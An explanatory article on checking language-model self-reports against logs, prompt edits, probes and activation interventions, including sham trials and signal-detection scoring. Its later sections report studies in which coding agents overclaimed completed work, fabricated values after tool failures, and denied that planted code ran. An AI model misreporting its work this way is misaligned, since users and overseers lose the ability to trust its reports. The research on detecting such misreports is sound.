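# Checking a language model's self-reports against independent reference points

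## Why a model's account of itself needs an outside check

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, and in ordinary work they often make statements about themselves, such as that they have read an attached file, that they picked an answer for a certain reason, that they would refuse a certain request, or that they are unsure. A *self-report* is a statement like these about the model's own input, actions, reasons, dispositions or internal states. People who build, audit or use these systems would like to rely on self-reports because asking takes much less work than investigating. But a false self-report can sound just like a true one. Checking it requires a *reference point*, which is a fact about the model that someone has established without relying on the model's word. For example, a log of the files the model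 opened is a reference point for the claim that it read one of them.

### How a model produces a self-report

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each position, a layer uses the current list and information from earlier tokens to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the list. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*, and the running total that every layer uses and adds to is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete.

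A language model processes a question about itself through the same steps as a question about the capital of France. The standard design has no separate component that measures the model's internal state and passes the result to the process that writes the answer. A report could still draw on an internal state, because later tokens can pick up information from the activations at earlier ones. But the model may instead have learned the same sentence in training, or worked it out from the visible conversation, including its own earlier replies. Someone who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which of these produced it.

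Training makes the problem worse because the text that models learn from is full of people describing their minds, in diaries, novels, interviews and forum posts. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this material a playbook for acting like an introspective agent, which a model can follow whether or not it is one. Suppose a user asks a model how it added two numbers. Many people have written down the schoolbook method of carrying digits, so the model is likely to describe that method whatever its layers actually did. A *confabulation* is a plausible account of one's own states or reasons that does not derive from them. The word doesn't imply lying, and a confabulation can even turn out to be true. Lindsey also warns that a model may correctly name something in its activations and then embellish the rest of its answer, so a report can be only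 partly confabulated.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. The researchers ran four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then asked it to judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, so the wording of the request was driving the answer. The models wrote a paragraph of reflection and gave a verdict even though the test was a little unfair to them, because temperature acts only after the last layer has finished and so affects the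 activations only through the tokens already chosen.

### The human precedent

Psychologists found the same pattern in people decades earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected experiments in which the experimenters knew what had influenced people's choices, because they had varied it, and then asked people to explain those choices. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

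In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers (Tide, in this case) from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Readers of a novel excerpt made the opposite error. Of those whose version described a baby's filthy crib, 86% said that the description had increased the emotional impact, but cutting it had made no detectable difference to other readers.

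Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering the process. If so, a stranger with the same theories should give the same answers, and Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Subjects read a long application file for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Subjects rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file read one-line descriptions of the facts and guessed how each would affect the ratings.

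The subjects' and observers' answers were nearly interchangeable, with correlations between .77 and .99 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Both groups did badly on three of the four ratings. The subjects' reports correlated at −.31, .14 and .11 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses did about as poorly. For ratings of intelligence, however, the correlations were .94 for subjects and .98 for observers, presumably because everybody knows what is supposed to make a person look intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson drew a rule from these results that still matters for language models: a correct report is no evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than what observers can guess from a general description.

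Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their results could not show that people are never accurate about their own thinking. They also accepted that people know a great deal privately, for instance about their current sensations and plans, and limited their scepticism to the processes behind judgments. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique in the *Journal for the Theory of Social Behaviour*, called their review of the literature selective and argued that the similarity of subjects and observers confounds the test. The second objection has some force, because when both groups are right, the subjects may have looked inward while the observers guessed well. The inference that both relied on a shared theory is much stronger when they make the same errors, since accurate introspection wouldn't produce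 those errors.

The human results may not hold for language models, which differ from people in almost every relevant respect. But researchers can use the same method, by varying the cause of a behavior, asking the model to explain the behavior, and checking how well an outsider would have explained it. The suspected mechanism also applies with little change, because a model trained on human explanations has absorbed the common-sense theories behind them.

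### An instrument cannot vouch for itself

Asking a model whether its report was true is not an independent check, because whatever made the report wrong can also make the second answer wrong. Similarly, comparing a thermometer with its own earlier readings won't reveal that it always reads three degrees high.

Philosophers studied this problem in human introspection long before it came up for language models. Goldman's *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* points out that science traditionally admits only methods that different investigators can use and agree on, yet scientists regularly rely on what subjects say about their own minds. Spener's *Calibrating Introspection* (2015) quotes a 2004 passage in which Goldman uses the term *calibration* for two tasks, finding the conditions under which introspection works and finding the kinds of content it is accurate about. The distinction is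 useful for language models because a model might report reliably on which files it opened but unreliably on why it preferred one answer, or do well in a short exchange but badly in a long one. A single score for "introspective ability" would hide these differences.

People's introspective reports are hard to check because minds are private. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, points out that two people who disagree about the temperature of a pool can both dip their toes in it, but no two people can introspect into the same mind. The outside measures of consciousness may also have been accepted because they agreed with introspection, which makes it odd to use them to correct it. Mckilliam thinks that repeated inference to the best explanation can overcome this problem. Spener looks instead to abilities that depend on introspection. People can focus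 binoculars, which requires noticing how blurred things look to them, and order roughly the right amount of food, which requires a fair idea of how hungry they are. Their success is evidence that judgments of that kind, at about that level of detail, are usually right, but it doesn't support finer or more theoretical claims about experience.

Most of what a language model reports about itself is easier to check. The operator can store the complete input and the log of actions, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training that define it) can run the same text again and record the activations. These records don't depend on the model's testimony, so the worry about derived measures mostly doesn't apply. It still applies fully to claims about felt experience, because there is no agreed measurement to compare them with.

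### Accuracy, grounding and privileged access

A match with a reference point shows that a report is true, but Lindsey requires more than truth to credit a model with introspective awareness, and lists four criteria.

*Accuracy* requires that the description be correct. A description that credits the model with knowledge it does not have is inaccurate. *Grounding* requires that the description causally depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard layered design) is correct, but it may give that answer only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting anything. *Internality* requires that the state influence the description without going through text the model has already written. If an experimenter pushes a model's activations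 towards some topic, the model may report after a few sentences that it keeps returning to that topic, but any reader could infer the same from those sentences.

The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is harder to establish. Lindsey requires the model to have registered a thought as a thought before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to produce the word "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the stimulation might then supply the final word. The sentence would be true and would depend on the model's state, but the model need not have registered the thought before the word came out. The paper's experiments plant a known concept in the activations and ask whether the model detects an unexpected thought. This tests the criterion indirectly, since the planted concept would not by itself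 lead the model to say "yes". Lindsey concedes that this falls short of a direct demonstration.

Song and colleagues instead ask whether anyone else could have known what a self-report says. They were responding to Comşa and Shanahan, who proposed a "lightweight" definition on which an accurate self-description counts as introspection if a causal process links it to the state it describes. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but few people would call this introspection, because anybody in the room could have read the same thermometer.

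Their own definition of introspection requires *privileged access*, information that a model has about itself and that an equally equipped outside observer lacks. More exactly, the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without that limit, an outsider could record and analyse every activation, and a model's report could hardly ever be more reliable. The definition is close to the rule Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. It also fits a view stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a process is not introspective if it yields knowledge of one's own mind and of other minds equally.

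Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its activations for everything it does, so even classifying a film review as positive involves reading out an internal state, and nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring anything *as* a state of the system. They therefore also require that the model represent its own representations, which is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion and about as hard to demonstrate. They acknowledge that this addresses only one family of theories. Some philosophers hold that people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others, and by that standard a model that draws correct conclusions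 from its own transcript is doing much the same thing as people do.

An evaluator doesn't need to settle on a definition of introspection, as long as they treat accuracy, grounding and privileged access as separate questions. The model's description of itself as a transformer is accurate but may be ungrounded. If a model's reported uncertainty rises and falls with its real uncertainty but is always too high, the report is grounded but inaccurate. The feverish patient's report is accurate and depends on the fever, but it involves no privileged access. A model that correctly predicts its own choices 60% of the time, when the best outside observer manages 50%, may have privileged access even though it is often wrong.

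Accuracy, grounding and privileged access also require different evidence. Accuracy can be checked directly against a reference point, such as a log that either contains the file or doesn't. To test grounding, someone has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. To show privileged access, the model has to answer questions about itself better than an outside observer answers the same questions.

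Whether an evaluator needs grounding as well as accuracy depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent ran the tests before it announced success needs only accuracy, and can check the log. Grounding becomes important when a self-report has to stand in for a measurement nobody can make. If the model would have given the same answers whatever its state had been, a run of accurate answers to checked questions is a much weaker reason to believe the next, unchecked one.

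## Turning a self-report into a claim that can be scored

A single self-report often contains several claims, and an evaluator has to separate them before choosing a reference point. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question, and the prompt includes a colleague's note saying the answer is B. When the user later asks about the note, the model replies, "I saw the colleague's note saying the answer is B, but it did not affect me."

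### Splitting one report into three claims

The *presence claim* is that the model received a note naming B. Checking the input record settles this. The input record is the complete stored text the model received, together with the log of its outputs and tool calls. The stored text must be what reached the model, because chat software may shorten a long conversation before passing it on, and a note still visible on the user's screen may be missing from the model's input.

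The *influence claim* is that the model would have given the same answer without the note. The input record can't settle this because it contains only the prompt with the note. The evaluator has to run the model again on a prompt that differs only in lacking the note, and compare how often it answers B. This kind of controlled change is called a *prompt edit*. Because the software samples each token, a model might answer B on six runs out of ten, so "the same answer" has to be defined before the test as the same probability of answering B. The evaluator must also decide whether making the model more confident without changing its answer counts as an effect.

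The *processing claim* is that the model represented the note and set it aside. The sentence doesn't quite state this, but most readers would infer it. An unchanged answer is weak evidence for the claim, because the answer would also stay the same if the model had barely processed the note, or if something else in the prompt had offset the note's influence towards B. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the model's activations. A *probe*, a simple classifier or direction that reads a property off the activations, can show whether they carry the information that the note favoured B. An *activation intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations while the model runs, can remove that information and show whether the answer depended on it. Even then, "set aside" is hard to establish, because the answer might stay the same after the removal whether the model had suppressed the information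 or had never used it.

These claims can get different verdicts. If the log contains the note, and deleting it cuts the rate of B answers from 90% to 40%, the presence claim is true and the influence claim is false. A single grade for the whole sentence would hide that difference, and would also hide that nobody had tested the processing claim.

*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) similarly separates behavioural self-descriptions from mechanistic ones. Behavioural self-descriptions concern a model's outputs and how they differ under controlled changes to the input, while mechanistic ones concern its internal features, circuits or parameters. In one of the paper's examples, a medical model tends to adopt the diagnosis a user suggests even when the clinical evidence supports a different one. An accurate self-description would mention the user's suggestion. An evaluator can check that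 description by changing the suggestion and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, and needs the model's activations only if the model also describes how it handled the suggestion internally.

### Which reference point tests which claim

The table extends this to the main kinds of self-report. "Main test" marks the reference point that tests the claim most directly, and a dash marks one that usually adds little.

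| Claim | Input record | Prompt edit | Observed behaviour | Probe | Activation intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model received or did: "I read the file" | Main test | – | – | Can show whether the model represented the content | – |
| What influenced an answer: "The note did not affect me" | Shows only whether an influence was possible | Main test | – | Can show that the information was present, not that the model used it | Can show whether the answer depends on the information |
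| What the model would do: "I would refuse that request" | Can supply past cases | Shows whether the wording changes the outcome | Main test | – | – |
| What the model knows or prefers: "I don't know the answer" | – | Shows whether the answer or choice is stable | Main test | Can supply supporting evidence | Can supply supporting evidence |
| What state the model is in: "Something has changed in my activations" | – | – | Indirect evidence at best | Can detect some states | Main test, because the experimenter sets the state |

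To test "I would refuse that request", an evaluator makes the request, preferably in a fresh conversation so that the model's prediction doesn't influence its response. To test a model's claim not to know an answer, the evaluator asks the question and scores the reply. Preferences are harder to check. An evaluator can offer the same two options many times, but if the model's choice flips whenever the options swap order, there may be no stable preference for the report to match.

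For checking claims about internal states, an intervention has an advantage over a probe because the experimenter knows what changed and doesn't have to infer the state from measurements. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method on eight models whose weights anyone can download, altering their activations and asking them whether anything had changed. But knowing what changed is enough to score only some questions. Ferrara also asked which concept the change had removed, and left that question unscored. Blanking out part of a model's activations removes no concept with a known name, so no reply could have been right or wrong. An experiment with a labelled concept would make the question scorable.

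Claims that a model feels something have no known reference point. If a model reports that a task distresses it, researchers might find a pattern of activations that appears with such tasks and show that weakening it changes both the report and the model's behaviour. That would be good evidence that the report is grounded, but it would leave open whether the model experiences anything. The sensible course is to score the part about the internal pattern and mark the part about feeling as untestable rather than false.

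### What makes a reference point independent

The evaluator should fix the reference point, and the rule for comparing it with the report, before reading the report, because self-reports are often vague enough to match something. If a model says that it "noticed some tension in the instructions", an evaluator who then searches the prompt for tension will probably find it. The rule should also settle details that can affect the result, such as how to treat answers that don't fit the required format. Ferrara dropped unreadable answers and got a pooled discrimination score of +0.004 over 11,216 pairs of trials, where zero is chance. Counting those answers as "no change detected" changed the score to −0.122. Neither score is evidence that the models could detect anything, but a researcher who chose the rule afterwards could choose whether the result was positive or negative.

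The evidence used to check a self-report has to come from something other than the model's own statements. This rules out asking the model again, and also some records that look more objective. For example, a coding agent may write "all tests passed" in a progress file. The file proves that the agent wrote those words, but whether the tests passed has to be checked against the output of the software that ran them. A second copy of the model is also a doubtful judge of whether a self-report is true.

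The model must not have access to the correct answer. If it can read the evaluator's log, or if the question is worded differently on trials with an intervention, it can answer correctly without using any information about its own state. Reports about the input are a partial exception, because the model can legitimately use the text it received. For these reports, the evaluator hides the scoring key but not the input.

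The reference point also needs checking. A log that omits some tool calls will make true reports look false. Running a session with a known number of calls and counting the log entries can reveal this. Probes need more care because they can seem to work by luck. Ferrara trained probes to tell altered activations from unaltered ones and tested each on 48 held-out examples. The probe for Mistral-7B was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ferrara then retrained it 200 times with the labels shuffled, so that there was no real pattern to learn. None of the shuffled versions reached 75%, but about one in twenty reached 62.5%. A probe with 60% accuracy on a test that small would therefore have been useless as a reference point.

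### Sham trials, hits and false alarms

Even a sound reference point gives a misleading score if the correct answer is the same on every trial. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations 100 times, and each time the model says that something has changed. The model scores 100%, but so would a program that always prints "yes". In an example from *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to each. The person may have an excellent memory, or may have complete amnesia and a habit of saying yes. Wixted notes that researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often.

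The remedy is to add *sham trials*, which use the same questions and settings but leave the activations unchanged. The experimenter mixes them with the real trials so that nothing in the prompt reveals which is which. Other kinds of claim also need comparison cases. A test of "I saw the note" needs conversations without a note, and a test of "it did not affect me" needs both questions on which the note changes the answer and questions on which it doesn't.

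The *hit rate*, H, is the share of real trials on which the model answers "yes". The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of sham trials on which it answers "yes". Both depend partly on the model's overall tendency to answer "yes". Signal detection theory separates that tendency from the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart. It assumes that each trial produces evidence of randomly varying strength, and that the respondent answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. Telling the trials apart requires evidence that is stronger, on average, on real trials than on sham ones.

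The measure *d'* (pronounced "d-prime") estimates the size of that gap:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means no discrimination. In Wixted's example, a person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms gets 84% of the answers right, while a person with 98% hits and 50% false alarms gets 74% right. Both have a d' of about 2, so on this theory their memories are equally good, and the second person scores lower because they say "yes" more readily.

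### Two invented models

Suppose researchers run 100 real and 100 sham trials on each of two models, one cautious and one prone to answering "yes". The cautious model answers "yes" on 20 real trials and no sham trials. The other answers "yes" on 60 real trials and 55 sham trials.

The cautious model's false-alarm rate is zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formula needs a correction. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a common one, the loglinear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each number of trials. Its advocates recommend applying it even when no count is zero.

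For the cautious model, H becomes 20.5/101 = 0.203 and F becomes 0.5/101 = 0.005. The z values are −0.83 and −2.58, so d' is about 1.75. For the yes-prone model, H is 60.5/101 = 0.599 and F is 55.5/101 = 0.550. The z values are 0.25 and 0.12, so d' is about 0.13.

| | "Yes" on real trials | "Yes" on sham trials | Correct answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 60% | 1.75 |
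| Yes-prone model | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 52.5% | 0.13 |

The yes-prone model has three times as many hits as the cautious model but almost no discrimination. With this few trials, the 95% interval for its d' runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so it may have none. Its "yes" is almost no evidence of a change, because 52% of its "yes" answers (60 of 115) came on real trials, and half of all trials were real. Every "yes" from the cautious model was correct, but its "no" is much weaker evidence because it missed 80 of the 100 changes.

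In Ferrara's results, Mistral-7B resembled the invented yes-prone model. It reported a change on 94.9% of the trials with an intervention, but also on 89.5% of the sham trials. Without the sham trials, the first rate would have looked like near-perfect detection. On the 74 pairs of trials with usable answers, d' was 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the invented model. The gap between the two rates is about the same for both models, but Mistral-7B's d' is higher because z stretches small differences near 0% and 100%. In a larger run with 3,646 pairs, its d' fell to 0.02.

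The cautious model's d' of 1.75 also needs a caveat, because when the observed false-alarm rate is zero, d' depends on the number of sham trials. With the same correction, no false alarms in 10 sham trials would give about 0.86, and none in 1,000 would give about 2.46. The choice of correction matters much less here, since an alternative that Stanislaw and Todorov describe, which changes only the extreme rates, gives 1.73. It helps to report the raw counts and how high the true false-alarm rate could be. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 30 control trials on a Qwen model and none in 50 on a Llama model, so the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. If real changes were rare, even a 3% rate could make most of a model's "yes" answers false alarms.

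A perfect hit rate causes a similar problem. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. In the first experiment, every model recognised all of its own pairs, so differences in d' came entirely from false alarms. According to the paper, these differences reflect how cautiously the models answered and shouldn't be treated as differences in sensitivity. A harder test would have been more informative than any correction to the scores.

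### AUROC and the chance level

A yes-or-no answer loses information if the model's confidence varies between trials. When each trial produces a graded score, such as a stated confidence that something changed, evaluators can use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with a tie counting as half. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

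Ferrara found a case where the graded score revealed a difference that the yes-or-no answers did not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that nothing had changed on all 94 usable intervention trials and all 96 usable sham trials, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, which is better than chance but far from reliable detection.

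Evaluators can also compute an AUROC from yes-or-no answers alone, as 0.5 + (H − F)/2. This gives 0.60 for the cautious model and 0.525 for the yes-prone one. Stanislaw and Todorov's formula, which estimates the AUROC from d', gives 0.89 and 0.54. The cautious model's two values differ so much because it answers "no" to both trials in 80% of the possible real-sham pairs. The first formula treats those pairs as ties. The second assumes that the evidence behind the "no" answers still differs, and that it follows normal curves of equal width on real and sham trials. Evaluators need graded answers to test these assumptions. If they have only yes-or-no answers, they should state which AUROC they computed and be wary of a result that looks good only when estimated from d'.

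The chance levels of d' and AUROC don't depend on the mix of trials, which is a reason to prefer them to the percentage of correct answers. If 90 trials in 100 are real, a model that always says "yes" is right 90% of the time, but its d' is still 0 and its AUROC 0.5. Questions with more than two possible answers need their own chance level. A model guessing which of 50 equally frequent concepts an experimenter planted would be right 2% of the time. Detecting a change and naming it are separate claims, so they need separate scores. The Qwen and Llama models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* often detected correctly that something had been planted but named the wrong concept.

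## Checking the report against the record of inputs and actions

The input record is the easiest reference point to obtain, because the software that runs a model can save it automatically and using it doesn't require the model's weights. It is most useful for *agents*, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can act. The model writes a *tool call*, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The software, called a *harness*, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. At the end, the agent writes a report of its work, which is often all that the user reads.

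### Keeping the record and scoring the claims

The record should include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages, any retrieved documents, and every tool call with its full result. If the harness cut a result short or replaced old messages with a summary, the evaluator needs both the original and the version that reached the model. If the agent passed work to other agents, the record should include their tool calls too.

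The evaluator then splits the report into claims and looks for the entries in the record relevant to each one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They marked a claim as faithful if the records supported it, and as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it claimed more than they established. They left a claim unresolved if the evidence was missing. For part of the study, they started with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. A withdrawal or correction is also a self-report, so they checked these claims against the records too, and could not settle 56 of them.

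A log entry supports a report only if it concerns the same thing the report describes. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a healthy result, but it was for an older version without the fix. An evaluator who searched only for a passing check would have scored the report as true.

### Foil questions

Checking the claims in a report won't reveal what the report leaves out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. To cover more of the record, an evaluator can ask direct questions, such as "Did you open the billing configuration?" Some should be *foil questions*, about items that were never in the record. Like sham trials, these expose a model that says yes to everything.

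Good foils resemble the real items. People who study a list such as "rest, bed, tired, dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave language models 12 lists of this kind and asked whether particular words were on them. With the lists still in the input, the larger models did not report related words that were absent.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) got a very different result by removing the models' direct access to the list. These models combine attention, which can access any earlier token, with a recurrent state, which is a running summary of fixed size. With only the recurrent state, the four models answered yes for between 45% and 99% of the related words that were absent from the list. Three of them answered yes for no more than 10% of the unrelated absent words, so a test with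 only unrelated foils would have made those three look reliable. For a coding agent, a good foil might be an unopened file in the same folder as the files it opened.

A question's wording can also push a model towards one answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this by asking the same question in several forms, including a neutral choice between two options, a yes/no question and a request to agree. An evaluator can do the same with a sample of questions about the record. If "Did you run the tests, or not?" and "You ran the tests, didn't you?" get different answers, the wording is affecting the result.

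Another option is to ask the same question about a changed record. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) used 100 synthetic logs in which a database query never returned its results. Each log had a "clean twin" in which the results did arrive. The judge model found no false complaints of missing data in 400 answers about the clean twins.

### When the record has left the context

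A model can reread its input only while the text is in its *context*, the limited amount of text it can use at one time. In long sessions, agents use *compaction*, which replaces earlier text with a summary or a selection. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, information that compaction discards no longer reaches the model in that session. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact figures and exceptions to general rules are among the first details lost.

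An evaluator can therefore ask the same questions before and after compaction, allowing "I can't tell" as an answer. Suppose the log contains "209 tests passed, 3 failed" and the summary keeps only "ran the test suite". Before compaction, the right answer to "How many tests failed?" is three. Afterwards, "I can't tell" accurately states what the model knows, while "none" is a confabulation. If the evaluator scores only against the full log, both answers count as failures to say three. Scoring against the summary as well shows which answers the model had grounds for. Few studies appear to compare agents' self-reports directly before and after compaction, so it is unclear how much accuracy falls.

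### How often agents misreport their work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. One task was a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted in the models' contexts. The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in a tool result, and a separate model compared each report with the list of unread files.

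Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

How often agents misreport their work depends on the task and on which runs are counted. The rates above come from tasks built to be demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Reports were misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs but about 55% of all runs. Yang and colleagues also found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of 435 reports sampled from ordinary SWE-chat sessions. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared claims of success with the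 final state of the software the agent was working on. On one benchmark, agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failures on some kinds of task, but in only 3% on another kind.

The errors lean toward claiming success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build other agents, found nine unsupported final reports, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An admission of failure therefore looks more trustworthy than a claim of success, although with only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as about 13%.

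Misreports are more likely when the input doesn't make a failure obvious. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mostly when the tool's response didn't indicate a failure. Agents that received an explicit error reported it honestly, so clearer error messages may prevent many false reports.

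Agents also make false statements about harmful events. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents working where a planted file could run in place of the software module they meant to load. Thirteen final reports mentioned the problem, and three of those denied that the planted code had run. Independent file-system logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials.

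Comparing thousands of claims with logs by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to another model, whose verdicts also need checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 claims that a model had already judged. The model had accepted 67% as supported by the log, but they found support for only 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure. Yang and colleagues built a detector that did much better. With instructions based on the kinds of mismatch they had found, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful according to the human annotations.

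### Training models to confess

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, which had claimed to have taken actions it never took. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed these false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the file reviews they did not complete.

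Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a *confession* after the main answer. The training rewards the confession for honesty separately from the answer, so a model doesn't lose reward for admitting that it took a shortcut. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the resulting rate of missed misbehaviour as low.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. They then tested the model on tasks where the system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines. Control runs had no hidden objective, so the truthful answer to the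 question about secret objectives was no.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. Training that never mentioned hidden objectives raised the score from 0 to 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of control runs. The reference point was the system prompt, so the result shows only that the model disclosed what it had been told to do. It admitted the objective whether or not it had carried it out, and the training did not make it less likely to pursue the objective.

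Confessions can be false too, so they need controls. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models trained on the outputs of teacher models, some of which had an implanted bad habit. One control model, whose teacher had no such habit, still gave a specific and sinister-sounding confession, and the wording of the question largely determined its details.

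Prompting for honesty takes less work than training for it. In Rocchia's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary answers failed to mention the missing query results in 73 of 100 logs. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut this to 9, though most of the answers then gave the outdated figure with a caveat. When Rocchia asked for a structured record with a section for unresolved items, the record stated in about 70% of logs that nothing was unresolved. Yet in a preliminary check that asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs. All 110 did have missing data, so a model that always answers yes would have scored the same. Still, the contrast suggests that evaluators should ask about specific events and not rely on a general request to disclose problems.

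### When a missing entry is decisive

If an agent claims to have run the tests and a complete log contains no test run, the claim is false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a session in which the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only read and searched files. The log would refute "I ran the tests". It shows that the agent had no evidence from that session for "All tests pass", but the tests might still pass if somebody ran them.

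The log must cover every way the agent could have run the tests, including through other agents and background jobs. It must also have no gaps. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that ordinary logs sometimes do. They kept a second log of the messages passing between model and harness. One set of 28 runs used SWE-agent, a popular harness. In 19 of those runs, the harness's own log lacked tool calls that the model had made. For instance, when a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

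On one set of runs, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean logs. A digital seal on the log would not have helped, because it only shows that nobody changed the file after the harness wrote it. An evaluator who plans to call a report false because an entry is missing should keep a second log for comparison, or at least run the test described earlier, which uses a known number of calls.

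### Rereading and influence

An accurate answer about the record is not evidence of introspection, because the model can read the record to find the answer. In Rocchia's preliminary check, for example, the model correctly said that data was missing from all 110 logs, but it had not done the work they described. A separate call had generated each log, and the model received it as a single message. Any other capable reader could have answered the question, so the result doesn't test for privileged access.

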